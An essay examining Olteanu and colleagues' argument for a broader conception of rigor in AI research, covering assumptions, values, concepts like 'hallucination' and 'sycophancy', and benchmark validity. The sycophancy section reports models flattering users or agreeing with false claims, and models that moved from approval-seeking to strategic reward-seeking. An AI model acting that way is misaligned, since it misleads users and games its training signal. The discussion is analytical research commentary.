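# Alexandra Olteanu's argument for a broader conception of rigor in AI

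## The argument that AI research defines rigor too narrowly

Rigor in research is the care and soundness that make work worth relying on. People in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades about whether their field has enough of it. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers mostly equate rigor with correct method, and should also examine a study's assumptions, values and concepts, and how they report and interpret its results.

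Alexandra Olteanu is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research Montreal. According to her Microsoft Research profile, her team studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. She wrote the paper with nine co-authors, whose backgrounds range from computer systems to law and philosophy. They wrote it after noticing growing tension over which research questions deserve priority, whom the field can trust to study them, and what rigorous work involves.

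Olteanu and her coauthors posted a preprint in June 2025 and revised it that November. The paper appeared in the position paper track, new that year, of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. A position paper argues for a view, and this one reports no experiment. NeurIPS (2025) reported that the organizers chose 40 papers from 496 candidates, about 8%, because they wanted to give a small number of papers more attention. The paper's selection therefore suggests that the organizers expected it to raise interest, but is only weak evidence that its argument is right.

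A construct is an abstract property, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly, so researchers must define it before they measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, the tasks might be a few thousand mathematics problems, and the score might be the share of correct answers. Olteanu and her coauthors use "responsible AI" to mean critical work on how AI affects people and society, including AI ethics and parts of science and technology studies.

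### The usual conception of rigor

Olteanu and colleagues say that AI researchers usually consider work rigorous if it applies mathematical, statistical or computational methods correctly. Theoretical papers are expected to have precise notation and valid proofs. Experimental papers are expected to compare a new algorithm with enough competing ones (the baselines), remove its components to see which of them matter (ablation), and include some statistical analysis, if only error bars. Researchers who hold this view also look for large or complex benchmarks and for methods that scale up or generalize. They give more credit to a phenomenon described in equations and numbers than to the same phenomenon described in qualitative research.

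Olteanu and colleagues trace these habits to common beliefs, among them that bigger models and datasets are better, and that abstract formalism is neutral and applies everywhere. They object that the list is incomplete, because a researcher can satisfy all of it without showing that a benchmark measures what its makers claim, or that the assumptions behind the study are true.

They cite sources for this description but did not survey researchers or reviewers, so it is unclear how widely the field holds this view. Examples are easy to find, though. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, and one of its prompts has the model act as a strict conference official and grade "scientific rigor". The model may give a high grade only to a plan with a clear hypothesis, experimental controls, baselines or ablations, valid metrics and credible methods.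 Clear hypotheses and valid metrics go a little beyond technique, but the prompt contains no question about the background knowledge behind the hypothesis or why the problem deserves study.

Some researchers instead object that the usual conception of rigor demands too much scale. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who faults a small, well-aimed experiment for using older models and not improving a leaderboard score. The paper argues that such demands set a minimum level of resources for research without making it more rigorous.

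Machine learning researchers have made similar criticisms before. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized papers for presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. Only the second of these is clearly a fault of experimental method. In *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) warned that many published findings do not replicate and that researchers present exploratory work as if it confirmed a hypothesis. They also listed a lack of conceptual clarity as a separate problem, and called it the most complex.

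Machine learning researchers had already complained about unclear concepts and loose claims. Olteanu and colleagues add attention to values and background knowledge, combine these concerns in a single framework, and argue that responsible AI researchers have been asking for rigor all along.

### The premises and what supports them

The authors do not number their premises. In order, the argument runs roughly like this:

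1. Every claim in an AI study depends on choices that come before the method (what to take for granted, what to value, how to define the thing under study) and after it (what to report, what to conclude).
2. The usual conception of rigor covers the method and leaves those other choices unexamined.
3. This neglect has contributed to unsound research and faulty systems, including inflated claims about what AI can do.
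4. AI researchers regard the consequences as ethical matters and leave them to responsible AI.
5. The underlying failures are failures of scientific integrity, which is every scientist's business.

Conclusion: every AI researcher and practitioner should treat the examination of those choices as part of rigor.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, and Olteanu and her coauthors back it with cases from the literature. One is software that predicts a person's character from a photograph of their face. The statistics may be flawless, but the assumption that faces reveal character is still baseless. For Premises 2 and 4, which describe the field's habits, the authors rely on citations and their own experience.

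Premise 3 is a causal claim with little support. Examples of inflated claims do not show that a narrow idea of rigor produced them, and nobody appears to have tested whether it did, for instance by comparing the papers at a conference before and after a change in its reviewing standards. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested other possible causes, which they labeled as speculation, including complacency in the face of rapid progress, a community that had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and rewards from the press and investors. Someone under those pressures could easily overclaim while holding a broad conception of rigor.

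The conclusion can hold without the causal claim. If a bad assumption can invalidate a study, researchers have reason to check their assumptions, whatever made the field neglect them. But the hope that a broader conception of rigor would improve AI research does depend on the causal claim.

The fifth premise fits some of responsible AI's concerns better than others. If a company sells a hiring tool that cannot tell good candidates from bad, the tool is bad science and also hurts people. Olteanu and colleagues are right that calling this an ethics problem excuses the scientists too easily. But if a government tracks dissidents with a face recognition system that performs exactly as its developers reported, people suffer even though there may be no scientific failure. Olteanu and colleagues list "unethical" next to "baseless" and "nonsensical" among the faults that careful statistics cannot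 fix, which fails to distinguish the two cases. They do acknowledge that rigor won't solve every problem in AI.

### The six facets and how they depend on one another

The authors divide the broader conception into six facets. Each concerns choices about one kind of thing, which they call its object of concern.

| Facet | Object of concern | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Background knowledge that informs which problems researchers address, and how | Do they state it? Is it sound, and do they apply it properly? |
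| Normative | Norms, standards, values and beliefs that influence the work | Do they state them? Are they suitable, and do the researchers follow them properly? |
| Conceptual | Theoretical constructs under investigation | Do they spell them out? Are the constructs suitable and well justified? |
| Methodological | Methods | Do they describe them? Do the methods suit the purpose, and is their use correct? |
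| Reporting | Research findings | Do they communicate them clearly? Is the presentation fair and well justified? |
| Interpretative | Inferences from the findings | Do they state them? Does the evidence justify them? |

The entries in the right-hand column all concern whether the researchers have made a choice explicit and whether that choice is appropriate. A careful reader can usually tell from the paper alone whether a choice is explicit, but judging whether it is appropriate takes outside knowledge, often from another discipline. A team may clearly state an assumption that is false, but stating it still helps critics see what to dispute.

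The order of the facets matters because a poor choice early on limits what good choices can achieve later. For example, Herrmann and colleagues point out that researchers in cluster analysis, which sorts unlabeled data points into groups, use at least two notions of a cluster. A cluster can be a peak in a mixture of probability distributions or a connected region of the data, and the two definitions may not pick out the same groups. A team that never decides which one it means can run its algorithm without error, report every number, and still be unable to say what it has found.

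Methods can also shape how researchers define concepts. Someone who has only a tool for fitting mixtures of distributions will be tempted to define clusters as whatever that tool finds. Olteanu and colleagues take the general point from older writing on psychology, where the choice of method could limit which concepts a theory could use.

One study's conclusion becomes the next study's background knowledge. Lipton and Steinhardt give an example. The researchers who introduced batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, explained its success by a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. They never specified how to measure that shift, and some later work suggested that the explanation was wrong. Another paper nonetheless presented it as well known. In terms of the six facets, a lapse in interpretative rigor in one paper led to an epistemic problem in another.

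Olteanu and colleagues say that the boundaries between the six facets are blurry and that there may be more facets. They decline to set criteria, and intend the framework to help researchers, policymakers and journalists discuss a piece of work. In her slides *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu writes that the facets are "not intended to prescribe certain choices" and that the point is to think carefully about choices and make them explicit.

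Because the framework doesn't set standards, two reviewers can go through all six facets, disagree about whether an assumption is appropriate, and find nothing in it that settles the matter. They would at least know what they disagree about. They might find, for example, that they accept a study's facts but dispute its values, which seems more useful than arguing over whether the study is "rigorous." That may help discussion, but a conference that wanted to accept or reject papers on these grounds would have to write its own standards.

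### Is AI work rigorous enough already?

Olteanu and colleagues argue that attention to method has left many problems unaddressed: research built on pseudoscience, treatments of gender that conflict with scholarship on the subject, systems unfit for their purpose, and language that misleads the public. They are responding to the view, which some researchers may hold, that AI needs only good methods.

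The reply is most convincing when the method was sound but the claim still failed. Lipton and Steinhardt discuss a skin cancer classifier whose developers reported "dermatologist-level" accuracy. The classifier had a low error rate on test images that resembled its training images, but dermatologists face a wide variety of circumstances that change without warning, so the developers were comparing performance on two different tasks. A bigger test set of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

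Other evidence of problems in AI research supports Olteanu's argument less than it seems to. Herrmann and colleagues collect many cases in which a supposed improvement vanished on closer study. In one, older language models beat newer ones once researchers had tuned the older models properly. These cases refute the claim that the field's methods are fine, but a defender of the usual conception of rigor would expect them too, and they suggest applying that conception more strictly.

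A better defense of the status quo, suggested by early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper, is that a fast, noisy research process might get further than a slow, clean one. One example is the 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the gains were so large and the experiments so expensive that delaying the paper to run ablations would probably have been a mistake. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted this example, but answered that much of deep learning's success came from careful experiments and that meeting their standards often took only a few extra days.

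It is unclear whether the same holds for six facets. Writing down an assumption takes an afternoon, but finding out whether it is appropriate could require collaborating with another department. Olteanu and colleagues do not estimate how much work that would take or how many studies it would save. They have shown that some AI work is not rigorous enough, but they cannot say how much of it falls short.

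### Do these questions belong to someone else?

The other objection concerns the division of labor. An AI researcher may think that questions of value or social theory fall outside the job, or may accept that they matter but feel unqualified to answer them. Olteanu and colleagues respond that researchers can't avoid these questions, because anyone who does AI work has already chosen a problem, judged it important and decided what exactly to investigate. Researchers can only decide whether to make these choices openly or tacitly. Many also claim that their work is relevant to medicine, law or education, which makes it awkward to treat those fields' questions as someone else's job.

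This seems right as an answer about scope, although the burden surely varies. Very little in a convergence proof depends on the researcher's choices about what matters, whereas almost everything about a tool offered to judges does.

The worry about competence is harder to dismiss, because researchers may be unable to assess an assumption even when they cannot avoid making it. Lipton and Steinhardt mention that specialization may be valuable, since the people who produce new ideas need not be the ones who carefully sort and distill them. Olteanu and colleagues agree that subject experts have improved AI work. It would be reasonable for every researcher to state their choices and share the work of judging them with others, but this requires less than the table does if the table is read as a list of duties for each author.

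### Nguyen's alternative account

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since categorized rigor differently. Nguyen (2026) begins *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* by asking how AI became so capable with so little theory behind it. The essay, a May 2026 preprint due to appear in a Routledge volume on the philosophy of rigor, distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor is clarity about basic terms and frameworks. Epistemic rigor turns findings into scientific understanding, and Nguyen breaks it down into reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Operational rigor is the reliable performance and deployment of systems, which developers pursue through benchmarks, testing, monitoring and safety procedures.

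In deep learning, operational rigor has taken the place of understanding. Neural network developers have no theory comparable to the one aircraft engineers use to predict how an aircraft will behave, so they measure performance, keep what improves it, and measure again. They use the same metric to evaluate a system and to improve it, and they can repeat this loop very quickly without anyone knowing why the system works. Doctors also work with partial understanding, but practical and ethical limits prevent them from iterating on patients in this way. Nguyen regards the imbalance between operational rigor and understanding as a feature of the current paradigm. Older symbolic AI, which followed explicit rules, was easy to trace and explain but performed badly outside narrow settings.

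Both accounts ask for clear concepts, and they largely agree on this, but they use "epistemic rigor" differently. For Olteanu and colleagues it concerns the knowledge that researchers bring to a study, while for Nguyen it concerns the knowledge that a study produces. If a team found a regular, repeatable relation between a network's size and its score on a test of "intelligence", the result would do well on Nguyen's criteria of reproducibility and predictability. Olteanu and colleagues would still ask what the team had assumed in treating intelligence as something a single score could capture.

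None of the six facets corresponds to operational rigor, by which Nguyen means that a system works dependably. The closest is the requirement, under methodological rigor, that a benchmark measure what researchers use it to measure, but that requirement applies to measurements rather than systems. A translation program that almost never fails has a good deal of operational rigor, even if nobody can explain why it is so reliable and its developers published nothing about it. The six facets are better suited to judging claims the developers might make about the program than to judging the program itself.

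Nguyen describes the earlier paper in a footnote as an alternative analysis, oriented toward responsible AI research practices, and does not set out to rebut it. But Nguyen explains how a field could advance quickly while neglecting much of what Olteanu and colleagues ask for, which makes the appeal to success more understandable. That appeal is still weak in one respect, because benchmarks can guide progress only while they stand in for performance in the world. Nguyen lists several ways they stop doing so: test questions leak into training data, image classifiers recognize cows by the grass behind them, and developers who optimize for a score raise it without producing the ability it is supposed to measure. Nguyen writes that to design a better benchmark, researchers need conceptual rigor to decide what a capability is and epistemic rigor to understand how existing systems fail.

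## Choices made before the method: assumptions, values and concepts

In Olteanu and colleagues' framework, epistemic, normative and conceptual rigor cover the choices a team makes before settling on a method.

### Epistemic rigor: what a study takes for granted

Epistemic rigor concerns background knowledge, meaning the facts and assumptions that a study relies on but doesn't investigate. The paper's main example is attempts to predict sexuality, political views or criminality from people's faces. These revive physiognomy, the old and extensively debunked doctrine that appearance reveals character.

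A study that claims to detect criminality from faces could still satisfy a strict reviewer. Suppose a team collects 10,000 photographs, half of them of convicted criminals, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. The classifier picks the right label 85% of the time, and the team adds baselines, ablations and narrow error bars without making any mistakes. These results show that something in the photographs correlates with the labels. It could be the lighting, if the convicts' pictures came from police files and the others from company websites, or it could be age, clothing or which neighborhoods the police patrol most. To conclude that the software detects criminality, the team must assume that character shows in the face, which its experiment never tested. Olteanu and colleagues call this a category error because the researchers treat a visible trait as a direct sign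 of an internal state.

The team could have matched the photographs for lighting, so a defender of the usual conception of rigor would be partly right to call lighting an ordinary confound that good experimental method would have caught. But the team can only control for explanations it thinks of, and to think of them it has to ask why a face would have anything to do with crime.

Olteanu and colleagues recommend two practices that would make researchers face this question early. First, researchers should read and acknowledge work in their own and related subfields, and trace the central claims they rely on back to their origins. Communities that neglect this can end up citing mainly themselves. Second, researchers should write down their assumptions and question them. Olteanu and colleagues want this for any project that depends on a tool doing something it cannot do or has not been shown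 to do. They also warn that researchers often choose a problem because a dataset or model is already available, without examining the assumptions that came with it.

These practices may not rule out a baseless project. The team behind the face study could add the sentence "We assume that facial structure reflects character" and cite earlier AI papers that assumed the same. The framework prescribes no particular assumptions and contains no test of good justification, so a reviewer who wanted to reject the study would need evidence from psychology and history.

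Olteanu and colleagues concede that stating assumptions may not settle the matter, but say it gives people common ground for working out their disagreements, citing Evelyn Brister's research on conservation disputes in central Africa. This seems right. A critic of the face study can skip the error bars and ask for evidence for the stated assumption, though that helps only if the team cares about the answer.

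Nguyen comes closer to offering a criterion. In Nguyen's account, scientific understanding requires researchers to validate individual findings and also unify them into a robust and generative body of knowledge. A classifier that predicts criminality from faces, and whose results fit nothing criminologists know, would do badly by that standard. Some real discoveries would also do badly in their first few years, so the criterion can't decide individual cases quickly.

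The face researchers could also retreat to the narrower claim that photographs predicted labels in their dataset, which doesn't require physiognomy to be true. A critic would then have to ask why anyone should build such a system, which is mostly a question about values.

### Normative rigor: what a study values

The values and norms that normative rigor covers can come from a discipline, an employer or the researcher's own life. The paper's example is AI personas, which are language models that researchers set up to respond as a certain kind of person would, to stand in for users or study participants. Olteanu and colleagues connect the idea to the AI community's regard for scale and efficiency. Interviewing 200 nurses could take months, while a model can simulate 200 in an afternoon. But researchers who study people often also value representation, participation and inclusion, and replacing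 people with models may conflict with those values.

This argument comes from *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, where Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) wrote that such conflicts "cannot be alleviated with better training or improved model performance alone."

The objection to replacing human participants with language models is that people lose their part in the decision, and it would hold even if the models were accurate. Angelina Wang, a coauthor of *Rigor in AI*, has argued with two other colleagues that language models used in place of human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups. A better model might fix that. But suppose a hospital is redesigning the software in which nurses record medication, and simulated nurses give exactly the answers the real ones would have given. The hospital learns everything it would have learned from interviews, but the real nurses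 have no part in the decision. They can't refuse to take part, bargain over the design, or hold the hospital to a promise.

How much this matters depends on why the study needed people. If a team wants to know whether users can find the "save" button, participants mainly supply information, so an accurate simulation loses little. But if a city consults residents about where to put surveillance cameras, the purpose is largely to let them take part in the decision. Olteanu and colleagues say only that personas *may* conflict with these values, which allows for both cases. A team that took normative rigor seriously would say which case it thinks applies to its study, and why.

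The paper also argues that researchers should weigh possible harms when they judge the significance of a piece of work. It compares this to consequential validity, an idea from social science measurement, citing a 1987 report by the psychologist Samuel Messick. On this view, people who judge whether a measuring instrument is valid should consider the consequences of using it, and of the inferences and actions that follow from its results.

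A company might choose warehouse workers with an automated test of spoken English that rejects people with strong regional accents, many of whom would have done the job well. Someone who believes in consequential validity would count this against the test. A skeptic could reply that a thermometer doesn't become less accurate when a guard uses it to keep people out of a building. The skeptic has a point, but consequences are often the first sign that an instrument measures the wrong thing. If the rejected applicants do well at another warehouse, the score was a poor guide to fitness for the work. When a score is accurate but someone uses it cruelly, it seems clearer to condemn the use than to call the score invalid.

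Olteanu and colleagues recommend that researchers make their values visible through two kinds of statement. An ethics statement describes the ethical concerns they faced and what they did about them. A positionality statement describes the backgrounds, beliefs and goals that shaped the work. *Rigor in AI* includes its own positionality statement in a footnote, where Olteanu and colleagues report unease about a lack of conceptual clarity in the field, ambiguous terminology, and research motivated by hypothetical or speculative settings. The statement discloses which work they were inclined to distrust, but it doesn't establish whether that distrust is warranted.

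The case for these statements would be stronger with evidence that they change research. NeurIPS has had authors write about the broader impact of their work, and Olteanu and colleagues cite analyses of the results, but they report no measured effect on what anyone studied or how. They say that researchers disclose ethical concerns inconsistently across AI communities. A statement may do little by itself, because researchers can write one just before the deadline, when it is too late to change the study, and a sentence saying that the work could have both good and bad effects fits almost any paper. Positionality statements can also put some researchers at a disadvantage, since someone from a small minority may have good reasons to keep personal history out of print.

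Another objection is that normative rigor makes rigor political. Suppose a reviewer who opposes predictive policing receives a competent paper on forecasting burglaries. If rigor includes having appropriate values, the reviewer can call the paper unrigorous, which treats a political disagreement as evidence of incompetence.

Supporters of the framework can answer that values are in the research anyway. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. (Margaret Mitchell coauthored both this paper and Olteanu's, so the two aren't fully independent.) They argue that "intelligence", like "health", involves a judgment about which abilities are desirable, and that researchers who look for a purely statistical definition sidestep that judgment. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers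 to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which makes economic value the standard.

These examples show that values enter AI research, but they don't show that reviewers should grade those values. Asking authors to state their values favors no party. People of any politics can check whether researchers followed the values they stated. For example, a team that promises to bring patients' voices into drug design and then interviews simulated patients has not followed its stated values. Politics comes in when reviewers judge whether the values are good. Some answers are settled enough to enforce, such as the need for consent from human subjects. For the rest, a conference could require authors to state and follow their values, and leave the merits of those values to open debate.

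### Conceptual rigor: what a study is about

Conceptual rigor concerns constructs, and the paper's example is "hallucination". According to Olteanu and colleagues, AI researchers have used this word for output that is nonsensical, contains factual errors, is not in the input data, or is not in the training data, and for mixtures of these.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) explain how some of the confusion arose. Machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source didn't support, even a true one. As language models became more capable, many researchers came to use it for any fluent but false statement.

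Liu and colleagues give an example in which two meanings of "hallucination" conflict. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might disagree because the answer is true.

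The definition of hallucination can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. For example, a team might give a model 100 newspaper articles, each about a different town, and ask for one statement about each town. The table sorts the hypothetical results and shows how many statements count as hallucinations under each definition.

| What the model wrote | Outputs | Nonsense | Factual error | Not in the input | Not in the training data |
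|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old fact that is also in the article | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fact from the article that is newer than the training data | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A true fact from the training data that the article omits | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A new mistake copied from the article | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| An invented falsehood | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gibberish | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
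| **Hallucination rate** | **100** | **4%** | **11%** | **19%** | **35%** |

A team that counted every output that met at least one of the four definitions would report 45%. The developer could honestly advertise 4% and a critic report 45%, while agreeing about every output. The definitions also catch different kinds of failure. Copied mistakes are factual errors that come straight from the input, while true additions are correct but absent from it. In 20 of the 35 cases that count under the training-data definition, the model did what the team wanted.

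Claims of improvement have the same problem. Suppose the team retrains the model to stick to the article, and the ten true additions and five inventions are all replaced by facts already in the article. Output that is not in the input falls from 19 cases to 4, a cut of 79%. Factual errors fall from 11 to 6, a cut of 45%. The amount of nonsense stays the same. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% would measure, and here the answer depends on which column is counted as hallucination.

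Olteanu and colleagues recommend conceptual clarity, which means saying which construct a study is about and how the researchers define it. The team might define a hallucination as a statement the article does not support. Systematization then makes this definition specific enough for the study. The team has to decide whether a reasonable inference counts as supported, and what to do if the article is wrong, before it can build a sound measurement.

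Liu and colleagues' definition is itself a systematization. It has a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true for the task; a view function *V*, which selects the part of *W* relevant to an input *x*; and a conflict policy *P*, which sets which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Together they determine a function *T*(*x*, *c*) that labels any claim *c* as true, false or unknown. An output is a hallucination if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one of its claims. The answer about Sherlock Holmes is therefore a hallucination if *W* is the passage but not if *W* is the real world.

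This is a clear improvement for that case, but the 100 town statements are harder to classify. If the article is the reference world and overrides any source that conflicts with it, the six copied mistakes count as true. The ten true additions count as false only if the team treats the article as a complete account of the town. Otherwise they are unknown, and unknown claims aren't hallucinations. Gibberish makes no claims, so it can't be a hallucination, although researchers have also used the word to mean nonsense.

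Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives another difficult case. A sentence about a basketball game says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that misleads readers as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. Under the definition from Liu and colleagues, whether the sentence is a hallucination depends on whether "Thomas played for the Grizzlies" is one of its claims.

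Systematization fixes a definition only for the study at hand, so researchers don't all have to adopt the same one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention an argument that disagreement about the meaning of "privacy" is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Someone who has just noticed an odd behavior may also need a loose name for it before anybody can define it well. But researchers can't combine results from studies with different definitions, even when the studies use the same word in their titles.

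### Terminological rigor and the word "sycophancy"

The last practice under conceptual rigor is to avoid terms whose other meanings could mislead. "Hallucinate", for example, ordinarily implies an ability to perceive. Olteanu and colleagues also take an example from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in which researchers treated a model's ability to link specific objects with a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination". Some evidence suggests that such words affect people. Olteanu and colleagues cite a study by Allison Chen and others in which portraying language models as machines, tools or companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that describing AI as an agent may hide the people and institutions that build it, deploy it and benefit from it.

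Olteanu has similarly objected to "sycophancy", the usual word for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. She says that the word implies intention and that AI systems have none.

The history of the word "sycophancy" supports the first half of this. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and note that its historical sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes agency and a motive. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes calling models "complacent" instead. But in ordinary speech "complacent" means self-satisfied, so it also suggests a state of mind.

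Many researchers avoid the problem by defining sycophancy through behavior alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a response that matches a user's incorrect claim, and counts only cases in which the model gives the correct answer to a neutral prompt. For example, a model shows sycophantic agreement if it names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user who insists on Sydney. The definition doesn't depend on what the model wants. The researchers do say that the model "knows" the answer, but they specify a test for knowing.

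Other definitions need more judgment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves toward it, and this results in a loss of "epistemic integrity", so warmth alone doesn't count. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes using an automatic classifier to judge whether its model Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Among conversations where people sought personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9% overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

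Even when a paper defines a term by behavior, public coverage may describe it as a motive, which is the kind of shift that worries Olteanu. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Science* that found sycophancy in all 11 leading AI systems it tested, and the article explained the term as overly agreeable and affirming behavior. But the same article opens with chatbots "telling people what they want to hear", which sounds a lot like a motive.

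A term's vagueness seems to do more measurable damage than its suggestion of intention. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviors qualify. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that openly give in to a user's factual or logical error, and only one covered subtle deference to a user's ability or status. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a benchmark that tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic in one that tests for excessive affirmation when users ask for advice. The two tests may have used different versions of Gemini, but they also measured different behaviors under one name, so changing that name to "complacency" would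 not resolve the discrepancy.

The second half of Olteanu's complaint, that AI systems lack intention, is itself an assumption. By the standards of epistemic rigor, anyone who relies on it or its opposite should state and justify that choice. Researchers can look for intention if the word means an internal state that steers behavior toward a goal, but if it means a conscious purpose, it is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple interactions went on to more strategic reward-seeking. This doesn't prove intention in either sense, but it makes the claim that AI systems have none less obvious.

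Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assume nothing about intention, because researchers cannot observe intention directly in most experiments. This is more cautious than denying that models have intentions, and it lets people who disagree about machine minds use the same measurements. A wholly neutral vocabulary may not be possible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests "agentic tool" for systems that act with some autonomy, to avoid equating that autonomy with human-like intention. But someone who thinks such systems might have intentions could fairly object to "tool".

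## From method to claim: measurement, reporting and interpretation

After deciding what it is studying, a team still has to measure it, choose which results to report and work out what they mean. Methodological, reporting and interpretative rigor cover these steps.

### Methodological rigor: whether the measurement fits the construct

Olteanu and colleagues accept the usual checks on method and refer readers elsewhere for most of them. They concentrate on shared methodological standards and construct validity, which they think deserve more attention. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its makers say it captures.

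The usual checks can miss a lack of construct validity. Suppose a team defines reasoning carefully and then operationalizes it (makes it measurable) as 2,000 logic puzzles. If models can answer half of the puzzles by noticing a word that the writers tended to put in the correct option, the score partly measures word-spotting. Another 20,000 puzzles by the same writers would narrow the error bars without making the score a better measure of reasoning.

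In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) found severe problems with construct validity in four benchmarks for stereotyping. The benchmarks consist of paired sentences. In two of them, the score depends on whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version. In the other two, it depends on whether a system correctly identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to in sentences that mention people by their jobs. Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults, then labeled 100 randomly chosen tests from each of the three larger benchmarks and all 120 in the smallest.

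The salmon in the title comes from a test that its makers labeled as being about race. The test begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon", and the model then has to choose between a continuation about an exchange student who starred in art shows and one about an exchange student who starred at football. Norwegian is a nationality, the word describes a fish here, and neither continuation is related to the salmon. The table shows how many tests had no faults, and how many had no faults or only basic ones, such as typos or changes to several words at once.

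| Benchmark | No faults | No faults or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

These benchmarks needed more than careful editing. Fixing every basic fault in CrowS-Pairs would have raised the share of usable tests from 3% to only 7%. The remaining faults concern what counts as a stereotype and whether a pair of sentences expresses one. These percentages depend on the researchers' own judgment, and a count of faulty tests doesn't show how much the faults change a model's score. But the ideal score on StereoSet is a 50% preference for the stereotype, which a model would also get by choosing at random between meaningless sentences.

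In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed a much larger set of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used an AI model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 of those and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. About 39% chose at least some of their material because it was easy to get, which can unintentionally distort a benchmark. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the exam would not predict how models handle larger numbers. About 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and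 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last two figures fit poorly with the claim that AI researchers equate rigor with correct method. More than three times as many benchmark papers included an argument for construct validity as used statistics to compare models. But people who build benchmarks may think about measurement more than other AI researchers do, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of realistic tasks. Two reviewers of the same paper also agreed only moderately. Still, the review suggests that AI researchers neglect parts of the usual conception of rigor as well as the broader one.

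Researchers can also test construct validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and should agree less with a benchmark of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as strongly as they agreed with each other. The two kinds of benchmark may measure the same thing, or a general ability may raise scores on all of them, a possibility the analysis did not rule out.

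They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. Either prejudice or poor reasoning might lead a model to answer John. Developers could therefore raise a model's score by improving its reasoning, whether or not it became less prejudiced.

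The case for shared standards rests on experience in other fields. Olteanu and colleagues credit the Text Retrieval Conference, run by the US standards agency NIST, with reviving information retrieval research by standardizing evaluation. Researchers agree much less on how to evaluate AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND uses "uplift" for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. Researchers cannot pool results from studies that define the term differently.

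### Reporting rigor: which results to present, and how

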